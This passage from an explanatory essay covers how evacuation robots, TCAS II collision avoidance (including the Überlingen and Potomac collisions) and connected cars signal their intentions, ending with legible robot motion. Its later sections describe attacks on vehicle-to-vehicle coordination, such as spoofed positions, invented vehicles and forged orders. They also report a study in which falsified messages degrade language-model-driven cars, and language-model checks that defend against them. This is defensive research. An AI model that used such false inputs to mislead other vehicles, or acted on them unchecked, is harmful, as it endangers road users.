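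The remark about the exit is useful if it is true. An apology can also get people to follow the robot, even though it contains no information about either exit, and a reason can persuade people even if it is wrong. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that explanations made people more likely to follow a robot when its directions differed from the crowd's movement.

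### What the robot could show about its own reliability

The 2016 paper concludes that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning". The experiments suggest that this warning has to come during the emergency, because people followed the robot even though an experimenter had said minutes earlier that it had broken down. The warning probably also has to be on the robot, since few people noticed the exit sign.

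In *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (2024), participants considered a robot less reliable if it failed to acknowledge its mistakes. A robot guiding an evacuation might therefore gain trust by admitting that it got lost earlier, when it ought to lose trust. Its message should be about the direction it is giving now, for example "I have not checked this exit".

Wagner advises against lengthy explanations and answering questions because they take time. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, "The other exit is blocked" takes two seconds. A 21-word apology used in the virtual evacuations, which explained that a camera had been repaired, would take about eight. That is a fifth of the 40 seconds in Nayyar and Wagner's simulation, or long enough to walk roughly ten metres, and in a corridor the people behind have to wait as well.

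A robot that leads people could talk on the way, which would delay them much less. Such a robot would be harder to build because it has to avoid obstacles and keep track of its followers. *Robot Guided Evacuation with Viewpoint Constraints* (2024) demonstrates a flying robot that guides a person along a known route while staying in view, but it assumes the person cooperates.

The quickest way for a robot to signal uncertainty would be to lower its arms and switch off its sign. Some people might then wait beside it, as two of the Georgia Tech volunteers did. The message "Follow the exit signs" would take under two seconds and direct people to the signs that most participants missed. Experimenters could repeat the dark-room trial with that message and count how many people turned back.

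All of this requires the robot to detect that something is wrong. A robot with an outdated map could keep pointing to an exit that no longer exists instead of lowering its arms. Wagner proposes testing evacuation robots every year, like other emergency equipment. Yearly tests would catch a door that builders had walled up, but not one that somebody had blocked on the morning of the emergency.

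## Two aircraft that agree which one climbs

Airliners carry TCAS II, the version of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System that tells pilots to climb or descend when they are about to hit another aircraft. Like the evacuation robot when it points, the system gives no reason for its command. It first exchanges messages with the same equipment on the other aircraft, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend". Suchy (2024), in *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) Tutorial*, counts about 30,000 equipped aircraft worldwide. The system needs no help from the ground and is a last resort when controllers have failed to keep aircraft apart.

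### From a radio reply to a command

A 2011 booklet from the FAA explains how TCAS II works. About once a second, a modern aircraft's transponder transmits a unique address. TCAS picks up the address and sends that aircraft a radio query, and the transponder replies with its altitude. The delay before the reply gives the distance, and a series of replies gives the closing speed. TCAS then estimates the time to the closest approach:

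time = distance ÷ closing speed

Two aircraft seven nautical miles apart and closing at 700 knots have 36 seconds before they meet. TCAS makes the same calculation for height, dividing the vertical gap by the speed at which it is shrinking, and it normally acts only if both times are below a limit. Aircraft that approach each other slowly could get very close without crossing that limit, so TCAS also applies minimum distances.

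The first message is a *traffic advisory*, "Traffic, traffic", which prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft and get ready. They are not allowed to leave their assigned path because of this advisory alone. If the danger continues, the system issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. The limits depend on altitude.

| Own altitude | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory |
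|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 ft above ground | 20 s | None |
| 1,000 to 2,350 ft above ground | 25 s | 15 s |
| 2,350 to 5,000 ft | 30 s | 20 s |
| 5,000 to 10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s |
| 10,000 to 20,000 ft | 45 s | 30 s |
| Above 20,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s |

The limits are times, so the warning comes on at a greater distance for fast traffic, unlike a car display that comes on at a fixed distance.

The design assumes that pilots respond to a first command within five seconds and pull up or push down gently until they are climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute. If the command comes 35 seconds before the closest approach, this moves the aircraft about 700 feet by then. At most cruising altitudes, TCAS aims for a gap of at least 600 feet. One crew's response is just enough if the other aircraft stays level, but it adds no separation if the other aircraft moves the same way at the same rate.

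### How the two units choose opposite directions

TCAS chooses a direction by projecting both flight paths forward and comparing the separation that a climb or a descent would produce. It avoids sending one aircraft through the other's altitude if it can. It then normally selects the mildest command that gives enough separation.

If both aircraft have TCAS II, the first unit to select a climb sends a message that restricts the other unit to descending. Usually one unit detects the threat slightly earlier, and the other takes the opposite direction. Both units repeat their messages every second until the danger is over. In the terms used for car displays, the message is an instruction ("do not climb") rather than a statement ("I am climbing").

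Occasionally both units detect the threat at the same moment and select the same direction before either message arrives. The unit on the aircraft with the higher transponder address then reverses its choice. The address works as a tie-breaker because the two numbers always differ and both units have them, though it has nothing to do with which aircraft is better placed to climb.

Safety studies cited by the FAA found that TCAS cut near-collisions to less than a tenth of the number expected without it, but that it would also cause a few new ones. TCAS depends on the other aircraft reporting its altitude correctly and on pilots responding as expected. An aircraft controlled by Emergency Autoland, which has no link to TCAS, would not carry out its half of the manoeuvre.

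### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were converging almost at right angles at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. One was a Tupolev Tu-154M flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and the other was a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots. Both had TCAS II. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructs what happened.

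A single controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual collision warning on his screen and the direct telephone lines. He was moving between two workstations to handle a late arrival at another airport. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried to phone him eleven times.

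| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend quickly because of crossing traffic; the message lasts almost eight seconds |
| 36 | The Tupolev's crew starts down; at the same moment TCAS issues "climb, climb" in the Tupolev and "descend, descend" in the Boeing |
| 34 | The Boeing's captain switches off the autopilot and starts down |
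| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot says that TCAS "says climb"; the instructor in command answers, "He is guiding us down" |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the instructor acknowledges it |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 19 | The controller tells the Tupolev that the traffic is to its right, although it is to the left |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent", but the controller does not hear it |
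| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster, and the copilot again says "climb" |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. A simulation by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the first pair of commands would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them.

The controller gave his first instruction before TCAS had issued a command, so the two did not yet conflict. TCAS had no information about his instruction, and a climb was the obvious choice for the Tupolev, which was about 50 feet higher than the Boeing and still almost level. When he repeated the instruction, it contradicted TCAS, but he could not see that. TCAS could send its commands to the ground, but nobody had activated the link. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds and did not clearly show the Boeing descending until eight seconds before impact. The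 Boeing's crew could not report sooner because the radio channel was busy, and by the time they did, he had seen the Tupolev start down, considered the problem solved and turned to the other workstation.

The Tupolev's crew had two contradictory orders and poor guidance on which to follow. Their flight manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions, but also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS command. International rules left the choice to the pilot's "best judgement". The Boeing's pilots had practised TCAS commands in a simulator, while the Tupolev's had received only classroom teaching and a cockpit familiarisation session.

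The BFU suggests that the instructor may not have known that TCAS normally sends the other aircraft the opposite way. The command "climb" doesn't indicate this. A pilot who doesn't know it has to choose between a controller who mentions crossing traffic and an automatic command with no explanation, and may not realize that descending means following the other aircraft down. The controller's reason was true and probably made the wrong instruction more convincing.

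### Whom pilots obey, and when a command reverses

The BFU concluded that following a resolution advisory (RA) without delay must be the only response allowed to crews. European guidance from 1998 already told pilots to follow TCAS if a controller contradicted it, but the guidance was not legally binding on either airline. The rule in the booklet comes from the FAA's *AC 120-55C* (2011), which sets out procedures for US airlines. If an RA conflicts with a controller's instruction, pilots are to "follow the RA". *TCAS II version 7.1*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, lists a 2011 European Union regulation that sets operating procedures for collision avoidance.

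The rule makes sense because only the TCAS command takes account of what the other crew is being told. A controller can see more of the sky, but the controller's picture may be several seconds old. Pilots may still disregard TCAS if obeying would endanger the aircraft, or if they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it. Relying on sight calls for caution at night. The Tupolev's crew saw the Boeing almost a minute before the collision, but the BFU found that nobody could reliably have judged its height or path from lights in a dark sky.

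Engineers also changed what TCAS does when a crew disobeys. The version in both aircraft could reverse its commands only if at least nine seconds had passed since the first command, at least four seconds remained, and the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These conditions prevented frequent reversals, which would have made pilots trust the system less. The aircraft at Überlingen descended at similar rates, close together in height, and never met these conditions.

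Eurocontrol had developed a modification before the accident. In its simulation, the modified system reversed the commands, and the aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had then climbed. Version 7.1 of TCAS II, whose standard was approved in 2008, includes new logic for this situation. It detects when two aircraft are both climbing or both descending with little height between them, and can issue the command "Climb, climb NOW" to the crew that is following its commands. After the aircraft exchange messages to settle what each should do, this check compares that plan with how they are actually moving.

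### Showing the command to controllers

Even with the reversal logic, the controller isn't automatically told what TCAS has commanded. Since version 7.0, TCAS has broadcast its commands to receivers on the ground when they first appear, when they change and every eight seconds in between. But according to the FAA's booklet, most controllers can learn of a command only if the pilots report it. Pilots sometimes report late or not at all, so controllers have given instructions in the opposite direction to the command. An aircraft's transponder can also report a command when a ground station queries it. When the booklet appeared, the FAA was installing equipment at 20 sites to collect those reports, but only to study how TCAS performs.

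The obvious proposal is to show TCAS commands on controllers' screens. At Überlingen, the benefit would have depended on which radar update showed them first. The refresh times in the BFU's report imply that the radar picture updated 32 seconds before impact, four seconds after the TCAS commands. If "climb" had appeared beside the Tupolev in that update, the controller would have had three seconds to notice it before he repeated his instruction. If it had appeared one update later, he would already have spoken, but he would still have had 20 seconds to withdraw the instruction.

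A screen would also show the TCAS command, which may differ from what the pilots are doing. In this case it would have shown "climb" beside an aircraft that was descending. Controllers would need to see the command and the aircraft's vertical movement together, and to know what to do if the two differ.

Regulators would also have to decide whether a symbol on the display counts as a pilot's report. Under the US rules in the booklet, controllers must not contradict a TCAS command once a pilot has reported it, and they stop being responsible for separating that aircraft from others once it starts to manoeuvre. The safest first step for a controller who sees the symbol is probably to stop telling that aircraft to climb or descend.

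### The limit near the ground

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports that 67 people died and attributes the collision to failures in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army.

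The jet's TCAS worked as designed but gave no resolution advisory because the aircraft was too low, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*. The helicopter had no integrated traffic alerting system. According to slides presented by the NTSB (2026), FAA guidance adopted by the airline prohibited the jet's pilots from manoeuvring on a traffic advisory alone. The jet's pilots did not hear the helicopter's transmissions, which were on a different frequency, and the controller never told them about the helicopter.

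The altitude limit makes sense because a command to descend could send a low aircraft into the ground, and because aircraft near airports often fly close together on purpose. According to the FAA's booklet, approaches to closely spaced parallel runways already produce many unnecessary commands. Lowering the limit would probably produce more, and pilots who keep getting false alarms may stop responding promptly to real ones.

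ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, replaces hand-written rules with tables that computers work out in advance, using a statistical model of how aircraft move and weighing the risk of collision against needless alerts. ACAS Xa is for airliners and ACAS Xr is for helicopters. NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026) describes simulations in which the helicopter had a development version of ACAS Xr. The risk of a near-collision fell by more than half, with no change to the altitude limits on the jet.

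That result supports giving the helicopter a way to avoid the jet, so that the jet's crew doesn't have to make a sudden manoeuvre just before landing. But the result comes from a simulation, nearly half the risk may remain, and ACAS Xr was still in development in January 2026.

### What a small vocabulary gains and gives up

The units on the two aircraft need to send each other only "up" or "down", so one unit's choice determines the other's. Cars have more to coordinate because they can brake, accelerate or change lanes, often with other vehicles in the way. The pilots hear one of a few fixed phrases, which they can rehearse in a simulator until they respond without having to work out the meaning.

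Even so, a short phrase can mislead. Version 7.0 of TCAS II said "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which always meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly. Some pilots did the opposite and brought the aircraft closer together. Version 7.1 says "Level off, level off" instead. It also drops the commands that allowed a reduced rate of climb or descent, so some aircraft now level off when a smaller change would have been enough. The FAA expected this to make aircraft stray from their assigned altitudes slightly more often. The change is still worthwhile, because pilots are much less likely to move the wrong way in response to the new command.

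The most important omission from the alert is any mention of the other aircraft. "Climb, other aircraft told to descend" would take two to three seconds to say, and it might have given the Tupolev's instructor the fact he needed. Pilots could start to respond at the first word, so the extra words need not delay them. But the phrase would be true only when the other aircraft also had TCAS II, and that aircraft's crew might ignore the instruction. Training can teach pilots the same fact without using any of the 35 seconds. This works for airline pilots because airlines can require them to take a course, but a pedestrian facing an unfamiliar car has had no such training.

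The earlier traffic advisory can hold more detail, because pilots are still looking and deciding. The NTSB's investigators favour callouts such as "Traffic, two o'clock, high, two miles, descending", which takes about three seconds. *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026), an article from the pilots' union ALPA, reports that the board wants existing TCAS units upgraded to give the direction of traffic. The jet's crew at Washington could get no command, but with such a callout they would at least have known where to look.

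## Cars that broadcast their planned movements to each other

Cars need to send each other more detail than the "up" or "down" that airliners exchange to avoid a collision. A useful message may have to describe several seconds of planned steering and braking, and many nearby vehicles may have no radio to receive it.

When a car brakes for a cyclist hidden behind a van, the car behind can measure the braking with its own sensors. The front car could also broadcast by radio whether it will stop completely, steer round the cyclist or drive on in a moment, and the message could arrive before any of that is visible.

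### What a car can send

The table lists the main kinds of message and draws on *Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024), a report from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. The report uses categories from SAE International, an engineering society that writes standards for the car industry.

| Message | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Position and speed | What the car is doing now | A car is in the right lane at 120 km/h |
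| Hazard notice | An event that has already happened | A car has braked hard |
| Planned path | Where the car will be over the next few seconds | A car will move left in three seconds |
| Request | What the sender wants to do and what it needs from others | A car needs the one behind it in the next lane to make room |
| Order | A manoeuvre required by an authorised sender | Cars must clear a lane for an ambulance |

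Position messages don't include a plan, so a car that receives one has to predict what the sender will do next. Hazard notices are sent after an event has occurred. For example, the Florida Department of Transportation's design for connected roads includes a *vehicle control event*, a notice that a vehicle has braked hard or that its stability control has come on. European hazard notices report an event without proposing an action, according to ETSI, so each receiver decides separately what to do.

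When a car broadcasts its planned path, this is called intent sharing. Drivers already do a simple version of it with their indicators, which they sometimes forget or set wrongly. A broadcast path gives positions and times as well as a direction. It can still mislead, because a small error in the car's estimate of its own position may put the path in the wrong lane.

SAE published its rules for these exchanges in March 2023 as *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023), better known as J3186. ETSI was still working on its equivalent in January 2026, according to *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios* (2026).

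### How two cars agree on a lane change

J3186 leaves many details to whoever implements it. Engineers at Toyota and at Miguel Hernández University in Elche, Spain, have filled in those details for a lane change on a motorway. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026), in *When Cooperation Should End*, describe the exchange in these steps:

1. **Intent sharing.** Every car broadcasts its planned path for the next few seconds, at least once a second.
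2. **Request.** A car would benefit from changing lanes, but a car in the next lane is in the way. If the two could manage it without braking harder than 3 metres per second squared, the first car sends a request every 100 milliseconds.
3. **Response.** If the second car can help, it sends an acceptance every 100 milliseconds. If it can't, it simply goes on broadcasting its own plan, which counts as a refusal.
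4. **Confirmation.** The requesting car confirms the agreement and repeats the confirmation every 100 milliseconds.
5. **Execution.** The helping car slows gently for one second, then holds its new speed and reports its status every 100 milliseconds. The requesting car moves over once the gap is large enough and the move is still safe and worthwhile.
6. **Timeout.** If no response arrives within one second, the requesting car gives up. An agreed manoeuvre also has a deadline, at most eight seconds after the first request.

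Each message in steps 2 to 5 identifies both cars and the manoeuvre, and gives the manoeuvre's start and intended finish. Without the confirmation, the helping car could easily make room for a car that never received the helping car's acceptance.

A manoeuvre can involve more than two cars. Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues (2022), in *V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service*, analysed a draft of J3186 in which a single refusal ends the negotiation. (V2X means vehicle-to-everything radio.) The draft also lets the sender address vehicles that take no part in the manoeuvre, so bystanders with a radio can learn about it.

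Cars can also coordinate implicitly, without a formal agreement. In a German research project that ETSI describes, each car broadcast its current path and other paths it would accept or prefer, up to about 30 seconds ahead. Each path carried a number showing how favourable it was for the sender. A positive number on the current path meant that the car needed help from other cars, and a negative number meant that it was offering help. *Cooperative Maneuver Coordination for Prioritization of Public Transport and Emergency Vehicles* (2026) examines an implicit method of this kind for giving priority to emergency vehicles.

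When cars broadcast their plans without negotiating, each has to infer what the others have decided. Explicit negotiation takes time, but *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (2023) points out that it lets every participant be sure that all of them have agreed to the same manoeuvre.

### How much time an agreement takes

The Toyota and Elche design requires a car to answer another car's request within 100 milliseconds. If no message is lost, the request, response and confirmation therefore take about 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels 7 metres. If nobody answers, the requesting car repeats its request every 0.1 seconds, or 3.3 metres, and gives up after one second, or 33 metres. *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that cuts this limit to half a second, or 17 metres.

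The radio link accounts for little of the full delay. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language*, list delays of 3 to 10 milliseconds for 5G links between vehicles and 10 to 100 milliseconds for the previous generation. ETSI's calculation of the full delay also includes processing sensor data, deciding what to do and running security checks.

A car takes longer to make room for another than to agree to do so. If it slows by 2 metres per second during the first second and then holds its new speed, it drops back one metre in that second and two metres each second after that. After five seconds, the gap has grown by 9 metres, about two car lengths.

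Suppose a car at 120 km/h detects a stationary vehicle in its lane 150 metres ahead, 4.5 seconds away. If another car agrees within 0.2 seconds to make room, the gap in the next lane will be about 8 metres larger by the time the first car reaches the obstacle, which may or may not be enough. Hard braking on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, would stop the car in about 70 metres. Even after a full second of unanswered requests, it would have 117 metres left and could still stop. If the obstacle were closer, losing that second could cause a crash.

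A car that is too close to an obstacle to negotiate with other cars should brake and send a hazard notice, since neither requires a reply. Negotiation is more useful to cars further back, which can receive the notice before they see the obstacle and have time to agree on lane changes with each other.

More warning also gives a car more potential helpers. In the simulations in *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations*, a car could ask the second vehicle back in the next lane if the nearest one could not help. The second vehicle back helped in 20 to 30% of agreements. The third hardly ever did, because a gap that far back could rarely reach the requesting car within the five seconds the system planned ahead.

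### Does it help to know the other cars' plans?

In *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination*, Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2025) tested the benefit of shared plans on a simulated five-kilometre motorway with three lanes in each direction, where a fifth of the vehicles were lorries. In one condition, cars predicted their neighbours' movements by assuming that every vehicle would keep its current speed. In the other, they used the plans their neighbours shared.

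The table shows how many attempted lane changes succeeded. Lighter traffic had 15 vehicles per kilometre in each lane, and denser traffic had 25.

| Traffic | Assuming constant speed | Using shared plans |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter, clear road | 57% | 85% |
| Denser, clear road | 41% | 79% |
| Lighter, stationary vehicle in the right lane | 55% | 85% |
| Denser, stationary vehicle in the right lane | 47% | 79% |

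A failure here is a lane change that a car abandoned or didn't finish in time, whether or not there was any danger. On the clear road in denser traffic, failures fell from 5.2 to 1.6 per vehicle per hour. Cars with shared plans also changed lanes closer to the time they had announced.

This is good evidence that plans are worth sharing, but the simulated benefit is probably an upper limit. The software calculated neighbouring cars' plans with the same rules that moved the traffic, instead of taking them from the contents of actual messages. This gave the cars almost perfect information about vehicles up to 500 metres ahead, whereas real plans would sometimes be late, missing or wrong. Most of the remaining failures in the simulation came from changes in traffic beyond 500 metres.

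The comparison also used a weak baseline, which predicted traffic by assuming that cars keep a constant speed. Assuming constant acceleration gave similar results, but a modern driving system could probably do better than either. The simulation also kept active negotiations at least 500 metres apart, so cars never competed for the same helper. In an emergency, several cars might send requests at once.

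The stationary vehicle is the closest the study comes to danger, but it stayed in place throughout and cars moved over to pass it. No vehicle in the study suddenly brakes, swerves or loses control, so the results concern ordinary motorway driving. The benefit of sharing plans could be larger in an emergency, because guessing a car's movements from its current speed works worst when speeds change abruptly. It could also be smaller, because a car in an emergency may have no settled plan to share.

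Trials with real vehicles are less common. *Real-world implementation of maneuver coordination service for unsignalized intersections* (2025) reports one at junctions without traffic lights on a closed test track. The messages included the paths of pedestrians or other vulnerable road users. Central coordination shortened crossing times and lowered collision risk compared with no cooperation. Negotiation also worked in more unpredictable situations but took extra time.

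On public roads, many drivers will be unable to negotiate with other vehicles. Wang, Avedisov and colleagues (2023) expect vehicles with different levels of automation to share the road for decades, and note that negotiation will not always be possible. A broadcast plan is still useful to any car that can receive it, because the plan needs no reply. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues argue that the standards, which make broadcasting plans optional, should give it a larger role.

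### Withdrawing from an agreement

Suppose a car broadcasts a request for a gap in the next lane because the lorry in front of it is slow. A car in that lane accepts and starts to make room, but then the lorry speeds up. The first car no longer needs to change lanes, but the second may go on making room until the deadline.

The research protocol *AutoMCM* (2021) and the draft of J3186 both included a message for cancelling a manoeuvre partway through, for cases such as a flat tyre, but neither settled the details. The published standard lets manufacturers decide when and how to cancel. *When Cooperation Should End* describes its design as the first complete one.

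In that design, the requesting car sends a cancellation every 100 milliseconds. The helping car must drop the manoeuvre at once, cancel any planned slowing and broadcast its new path within 100 milliseconds. When the requesting car receives that broadcast, it stops sending cancellations, and both cars can make other agreements. At 120 km/h, the helping car travels at most 3.3 metres between receiving a cancellation and broadcasting its new path. A pedestrian who has started to cross because of a light on a car cannot change course nearly as fast.

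In simulations, letting cars cancel agreements halved the average time they spent in agreements that failed. In medium and heavy traffic, cars started 20 to 30% more negotiations, but successful lane changes rose by only 5 to 7% across most of those traffic levels because many of the extra agreements were also cancelled. Cancellations outnumbered the failures that had occurred when cars couldn't cancel.

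Agreements are abandoned partly because of the cancellation rule, under which a car withdraws as soon as it has no incentive to change lanes. In unsteady traffic, that incentive can disappear and return within seconds. Frequent cancellations won't erode trust as frequent TCAS reversals can among pilots, but every abandoned agreement may have slowed another car for nothing. The rule also depends only on whether a lane change is still worthwhile, so it doesn't cover a burst tyre or failing brakes, when withdrawing matters most.

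Lost messages can also cause problems. Under the rules in the paper, a helping car leaves an agreement when it receives a different message or when the deadline passes. If the requesting car's radio fails, the helper could keep to the agreement for up to eight seconds after the first request, or 267 metres at 120 km/h. This does little harm in a lane change, where the helper is only driving slightly slower, but it could be dangerous at a junction, where one car might cross on the assumption that another will wait. A recent protocol for aircraft, *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026), is stricter in that a receiver that misses a commitment message does not treat the agreement as lasting indefinitely.

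### A signed message can still be false

Under J3186, each car attaches a digital signature to its messages, so receivers can check that a message comes from a car with a valid certificate and hasn't been altered on the way. This stops anyone without a certificate from posing as a car, but a car that has a faulty sensor or has been tampered with can still validly sign a false message.

Monteuuis and colleagues identified 16 possible attacks on the draft standard and rated eight of them high-risk. Most would be easy to repeat because they need no special hardware. An attacker could misreport a car's position or plans, invent vehicles, refuse every request or draw other cars into conflicting manoeuvres.

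A receiving car can test a message in several ways:

- It can look for the vehicle with its own cameras.
- It can check the map, since nobody can change into a lane that doesn't exist.
- It can compare the announced plan with the sender's position reports to see whether the car is doing what it announced.
- It can compare the message with those from other cars nearby.

None of these checks is conclusive. For example, a planned speed far above the limit looks false, but it may be true if the sender is an ambulance. If the checks are too strict, cars will reject true warnings.

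The checks are also weakest when a warning is about something the receiving car can't see, which is when warnings are most useful. If a cyclist is hidden behind a van, the car's cameras can't confirm a warning about the cyclist. If no third car can see the cyclist either, the receiving car has only the sender's message to rely on. The message includes the attacker's certificate, which helps the authorities find the attacker later but doesn't help a car that has to react within a second.

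ETSI's report lists the ability to detect and report such misbehaviour as a requirement for receiving cars. ETSI asks for particular attention to orders, which only authorised senders may issue. In the draft of J3186, special vehicles such as police cars and ambulances did not negotiate, so a forged order could do more damage than a forged request. ETSI would still let the receiving car check an order and decide whether to carry it out.

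### Messages in ordinary language

The messages described so far have fixed fields, such as a path or a time. *Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language* proposes that cars send each other sentences instead. In one example, a car is slowing down "because there's a cyclist on the right shoulder who appears unsteady". The sentence takes less than 100 bytes and includes the reason for slowing, which a list of positions and speeds would omit. Cars from different manufacturers could also interpret it, as could people.

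In *LangCoop*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a system in which each car uses an AI model that can interpret images and text to describe the scene, the objects in it, and the car's next goal and intended action. The car sends this description to other cars, along with its position and speed, in a message of less than two kilobytes.

Sentences can be ambiguous in ways that coordinates are not. A vehicle that one car describes as "approaching from the left" may be approaching from the right for a car facing the other way. *SafeCoop* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to turn the phrase into a distance and an angle, recalculates these for the receiving car, and then writes a new sentence. For simple facts about position, sending the numbers directly would be easier.

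The same study tested the effects of false messages between cars in 32 critical scenarios in a driving simulator. Each scenario had four connected cars, driven by the language model GPT-4.1-mini, among other traffic, pedestrians and cyclists. The researchers falsified information in the messages about the scene, nearby objects, the sender's intentions, or its position and speed. The driving score rewards cars for completing their route and penalises collisions and other infractions.

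| Condition | Driving score | Route completed | Collisions with vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, true messages | 55.9 | 72% | 0.51 |
| No cooperation | 34.7 | 56% | 1.04 |
| Some or all messages lost | 39.6 | 58% | 1.49 |
| Messages delayed or repeated | 42.3 | 58% | 0.58 |
| Messages falsified | 30.3 | 43% | 0.55 |
| Messages falsified, with defences | 51.3 | 63% | 0.49 |

Cars that received falsified messages scored lower than cars that didn't exchange messages, mainly because they completed less of their route. They hit other vehicles about half as often. Collisions with vehicles were most frequent when messages went missing, and more frequent than when cars didn't exchange messages. The cars may have relied on messages that then didn't arrive, although the study doesn't establish this.

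Small differences between these scores may be due to chance. When the researchers added invented senders to amplify the falsification, the score was 35.1, slightly better than with falsification alone.

The defences were three checks, each using a language model. One looked for harmful or malicious content, another compared the message with what the receiving car could see, and the third compared it with other cars' messages and with the sender's earlier ones. The system then ignored messages that seemed too suspicious. This recovered about four-fifths of the points lost to falsification. On a scale that counts both missed attacks and false alarms, detection scored 62% for falsified messages but only 33% for delayed or repeated ones, whose content had been true a few seconds earlier.

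Cars could limit the damage from false messages by letting unconfirmed messages make them more cautious but never less so. A car could slow down after an unconfirmed warning, but it would not pull out because of an unconfirmed message that another car will make room. This would prevent some of the worst outcomes, but an attacker could still make a line of cars brake unnecessarily, and sudden braking on a motorway is dangerous. Slowing gently would be a reasonable compromise when there is enough distance.

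### How long the language models take

The simulator moved traffic forward only after every model had responded, so a car could take as long as it needed to read a message, check it and choose an action without anything getting closer. The driving scores therefore do not reflect the effects of delay.

Gao and colleagues timed the defences separately. Depending on the model, the three checks took between 0.73 and 3.10 seconds, even though they ran at the same time. All of these times exceed the limit of 20 to 500 milliseconds that the study gives for real-time use. The table converts the delays into distance travelled at 120 km/h.

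| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 5G radio link | 0.003–0.01 s | 0.1–0.3 m |
| Request, response and confirmation, with no messages lost | about 0.2 s | 7 m |
| Language checks, fastest model | 0.73 s | 24 m |
| Language checks, model used for the driving scores | 0.98 s | 33 m |
| Language checks, slowest model | 3.10 s | 103 m |

These times cover only the checks. The sending car also has to compose its message, and the receiving car has to decide how to respond. In the earlier example of a stationary vehicle 150 metres ahead, the slowest checks would leave 47 metres, less than the 70 metres needed to stop.

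The six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be considerably faster. A smaller model trained for this one task might also be faster. Faster models were not always less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best detection score of the six and took only a hundredth of a second longer than the fastest model, GPT-4.1-mini, which detected very little.

Until such a system reliably meets the limit, fixed messages are better for the last few seconds. A receiving car can act on "braking hard" without a language model. Sentences work better when there is time to use the reason they give, such as when explaining to cars half a kilometre back why a lane has stopped moving.

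In *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 400 publications on cooperation between automated vehicles and found that most testing still takes place in simulation or on prepared data. They regard the speed, reliability and safety of language models in driving decisions as open questions. Researchers could start to test speed by rerunning the SafeCoop scenarios with traffic moving while the models work.

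## Robots whose movement shows which way they will pass

A delivery robot and a nurse are approaching each other in a hospital corridor when a trolley rolls out of a side room in front of the robot. Unlike a car, which can receive another car's planned path by radio, the nurse has to judge from the robot's movement which side of the corridor it will take. If they both choose the same side, they may collide.

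A driving robot's movement can show people which way it will pass, without extra equipment or a shared language. Engineers can calculate which movements will make the robot's aim clear early. The same mathematics helps explain when this method fails and how a robot could use it to mislead people.

### Legible and predictable movement as probabilities

In 2013, Dragan and colleagues defined legible and predictable motion by two inferences that run in opposite directions. P(A | B) means the probability of A if B is true. A robot moves legibly if it chooses the movement that maximises

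P(aim | movement)

This is how strongly someone who has seen the movement should believe in the robot's true aim. A robot moves predictably if it maximises

P(movement | aim)

This is how likely the movement is for a robot that has that aim. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(aim | movement) = P(movement | aim) × P(aim) ÷ P(movement)

P(aim) is how likely the observer thought the aim was before the robot moved, and P(movement) is how common the movement is across all possible aims.

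Suppose the nurse thinks the robot is equally likely to pass on her left or her right. Of the robots that will pass on her right, 80% drive straight for the first two metres and 20% move to her right at once. Of those that will pass on her left, 80% drive straight at first, 18% move to her left and 2% move to her right.

Driving straight is the predictable choice for a robot that will pass on the right, but it leaves the bystander only 50% sure that the robot will pass on that side. Moving right at once is only a quarter as common, yet it makes her 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.02), or 91%, sure.

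Legible and predictable motion coincide when the movement people expect for the robot's true goal would be very unlikely for any other goal. A robot heading for the north end of a corridor drives north, which nobody would expect of a robot heading south, so swerving can't make its destination any clearer. Dragan and Srinivasa's *Generating Legible Motion* gives another case, a robot reaching for the middle of three objects. Swinging to either side would suggest one of the outer objects, so the direct reach is also the clearest.

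### How attention changes what people infer

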